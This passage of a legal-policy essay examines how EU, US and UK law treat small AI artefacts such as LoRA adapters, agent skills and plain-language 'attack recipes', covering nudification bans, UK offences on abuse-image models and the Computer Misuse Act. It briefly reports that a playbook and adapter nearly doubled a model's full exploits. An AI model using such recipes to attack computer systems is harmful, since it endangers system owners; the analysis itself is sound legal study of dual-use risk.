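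Computing power is a poor measure of what a recipe can do. EvoHunt's GLM playbook and its adapter text nearly doubled the number of full exploits the 27B student achieved, without any training. The one-third compute threshold spares small developers from paperwork meant for large companies, but it misses small files with large effects. There may be a little flexibility for LoRA adapters, because *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the threshold as a presumption, with each modification assessed on its own facts. It advises developers who fall below the threshold to consider carefully whether the obligations apply to them.

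EU criminal law is more relevant to attack recipes. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish people who distribute programs designed or adapted mainly for attacking computer systems, if they intend the programs to be used for an attack. A skill with scripts could contain such a program. A playbook in ordinary language might not count as one, even though an agent could use it to attack the same target.

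### The EU ban on tools for sexual images

On 24 July 2026 the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). The amendment bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. The bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led the negotiations, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

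An app that removes the clothes from a photograph is plainly an AI system. A LoRA adapter that depicts a particular woman is harder to classify, because it does nothing until someone adds it to a base model. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the new prohibitions cover placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Under the Act, placing something on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A company that offered the adapter together with a model would struggle to avoid the ban, but a hobbyist who uploaded only the adapter might have a defence that it is not an AI system and that the upload was not commercial.

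US federal law concentrates on the images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover the adapters used to make them.

### British offences aimed at the file itself

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt "a thing" for creating images of child sexual abuse or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The Act defines "thing" to include a program, a service and information in electronic form, so an adapter counts whether it is classed as a model or a system, and a set of instructions on a computer could count too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

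The government's factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the images were already illegal but models optimised to produce them were not. Offenders were training models on abuse images, or on pictures of a specific child, and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a web page linking to optimised models depicting 128 named victims. The factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

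Since 2015 it has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess an item containing advice or guidance on sexually abusing children, but the definition left out guidance on creating most AI-generated abuse images. Section 75 of the 2026 Act extends the offence to cover such guidance. According to the factsheet, in March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found a guide to making abuse images with a mainstream image generator, and in May it found another on training models with existing abuse images. Under the new wording, a person could commit an offence just by possessing a text recipe like these.

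Under section 72, a site that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it once it finds out. Code hosts therefore have a strong reason to act on reports, but they do not have to inspect every upload.

Neither section 72 nor section 75 was in force in August 2026. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, and only certain provisions began on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Separate offences cover tools that make fake intimate images, including images of adults. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), dated 15 October, provides police guidance on these offences.

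### Whether the British wording could cover dual-use recipes

If Parliament copied section 72 but replaced the abuse images with unauthorised access to computers, it would be an offence to make, possess or supply anything made for breaking into computers or for facilitating a break-in. The offence would clearly cover a ransomware skill. It would arguably also cover Outflank's plug-ins for Cobalt Strike, which red teams use with their clients' permission, and a playbook that finds flaws for maintainers to fix.

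The wording works for abuse images because making them is almost always a crime. Breaking into a computer is a crime only without permission, and nobody can tell from a file whether its user will have permission. A court would have to ask why the author made the file, which brings back the problem of proving intent.

The defences would also be a poor fit for security work. People can avoid conviction under section 72 by proving that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the thing was, but a security professional knows what an attack skill is for. Another defence covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A red team, and perhaps a volunteer maintainer, could rely on it, but they would have to prove their purpose in court. Many people would delete a useful playbook to avoid that risk.

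Ministers can also permit selected organisations to possess image generators for testing. Doing the same for attack recipes would amount to a licensing system, and the volunteers who benefit most from free recipes would be among the least able to get a licence.

The UK already has a law that fits dual-use recipes better. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an article intending it to be used for a computer crime, or believing that it is likely to be. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so a playbook, a skill and an adapter can all qualify. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and merely having the file is not an offence under this section.

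The word "likely" causes a problem for open publication. If one in a thousand people who download a playbook is a criminal, any given copy almost certainly has a lawful user. But after 5,000 downloads, about five criminals will have it, and an author who thought about this would have to believe that someone was likely to misuse it. The danger is reduced because, under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the article is widely used for legitimate purposes and whether its author developed it solely for crime. An established security firm can answer those questions easily. Someone posting a new and unusually powerful playbook has no record of legitimate use, and a written risk assessment that predicted misuse could be used as evidence against them.
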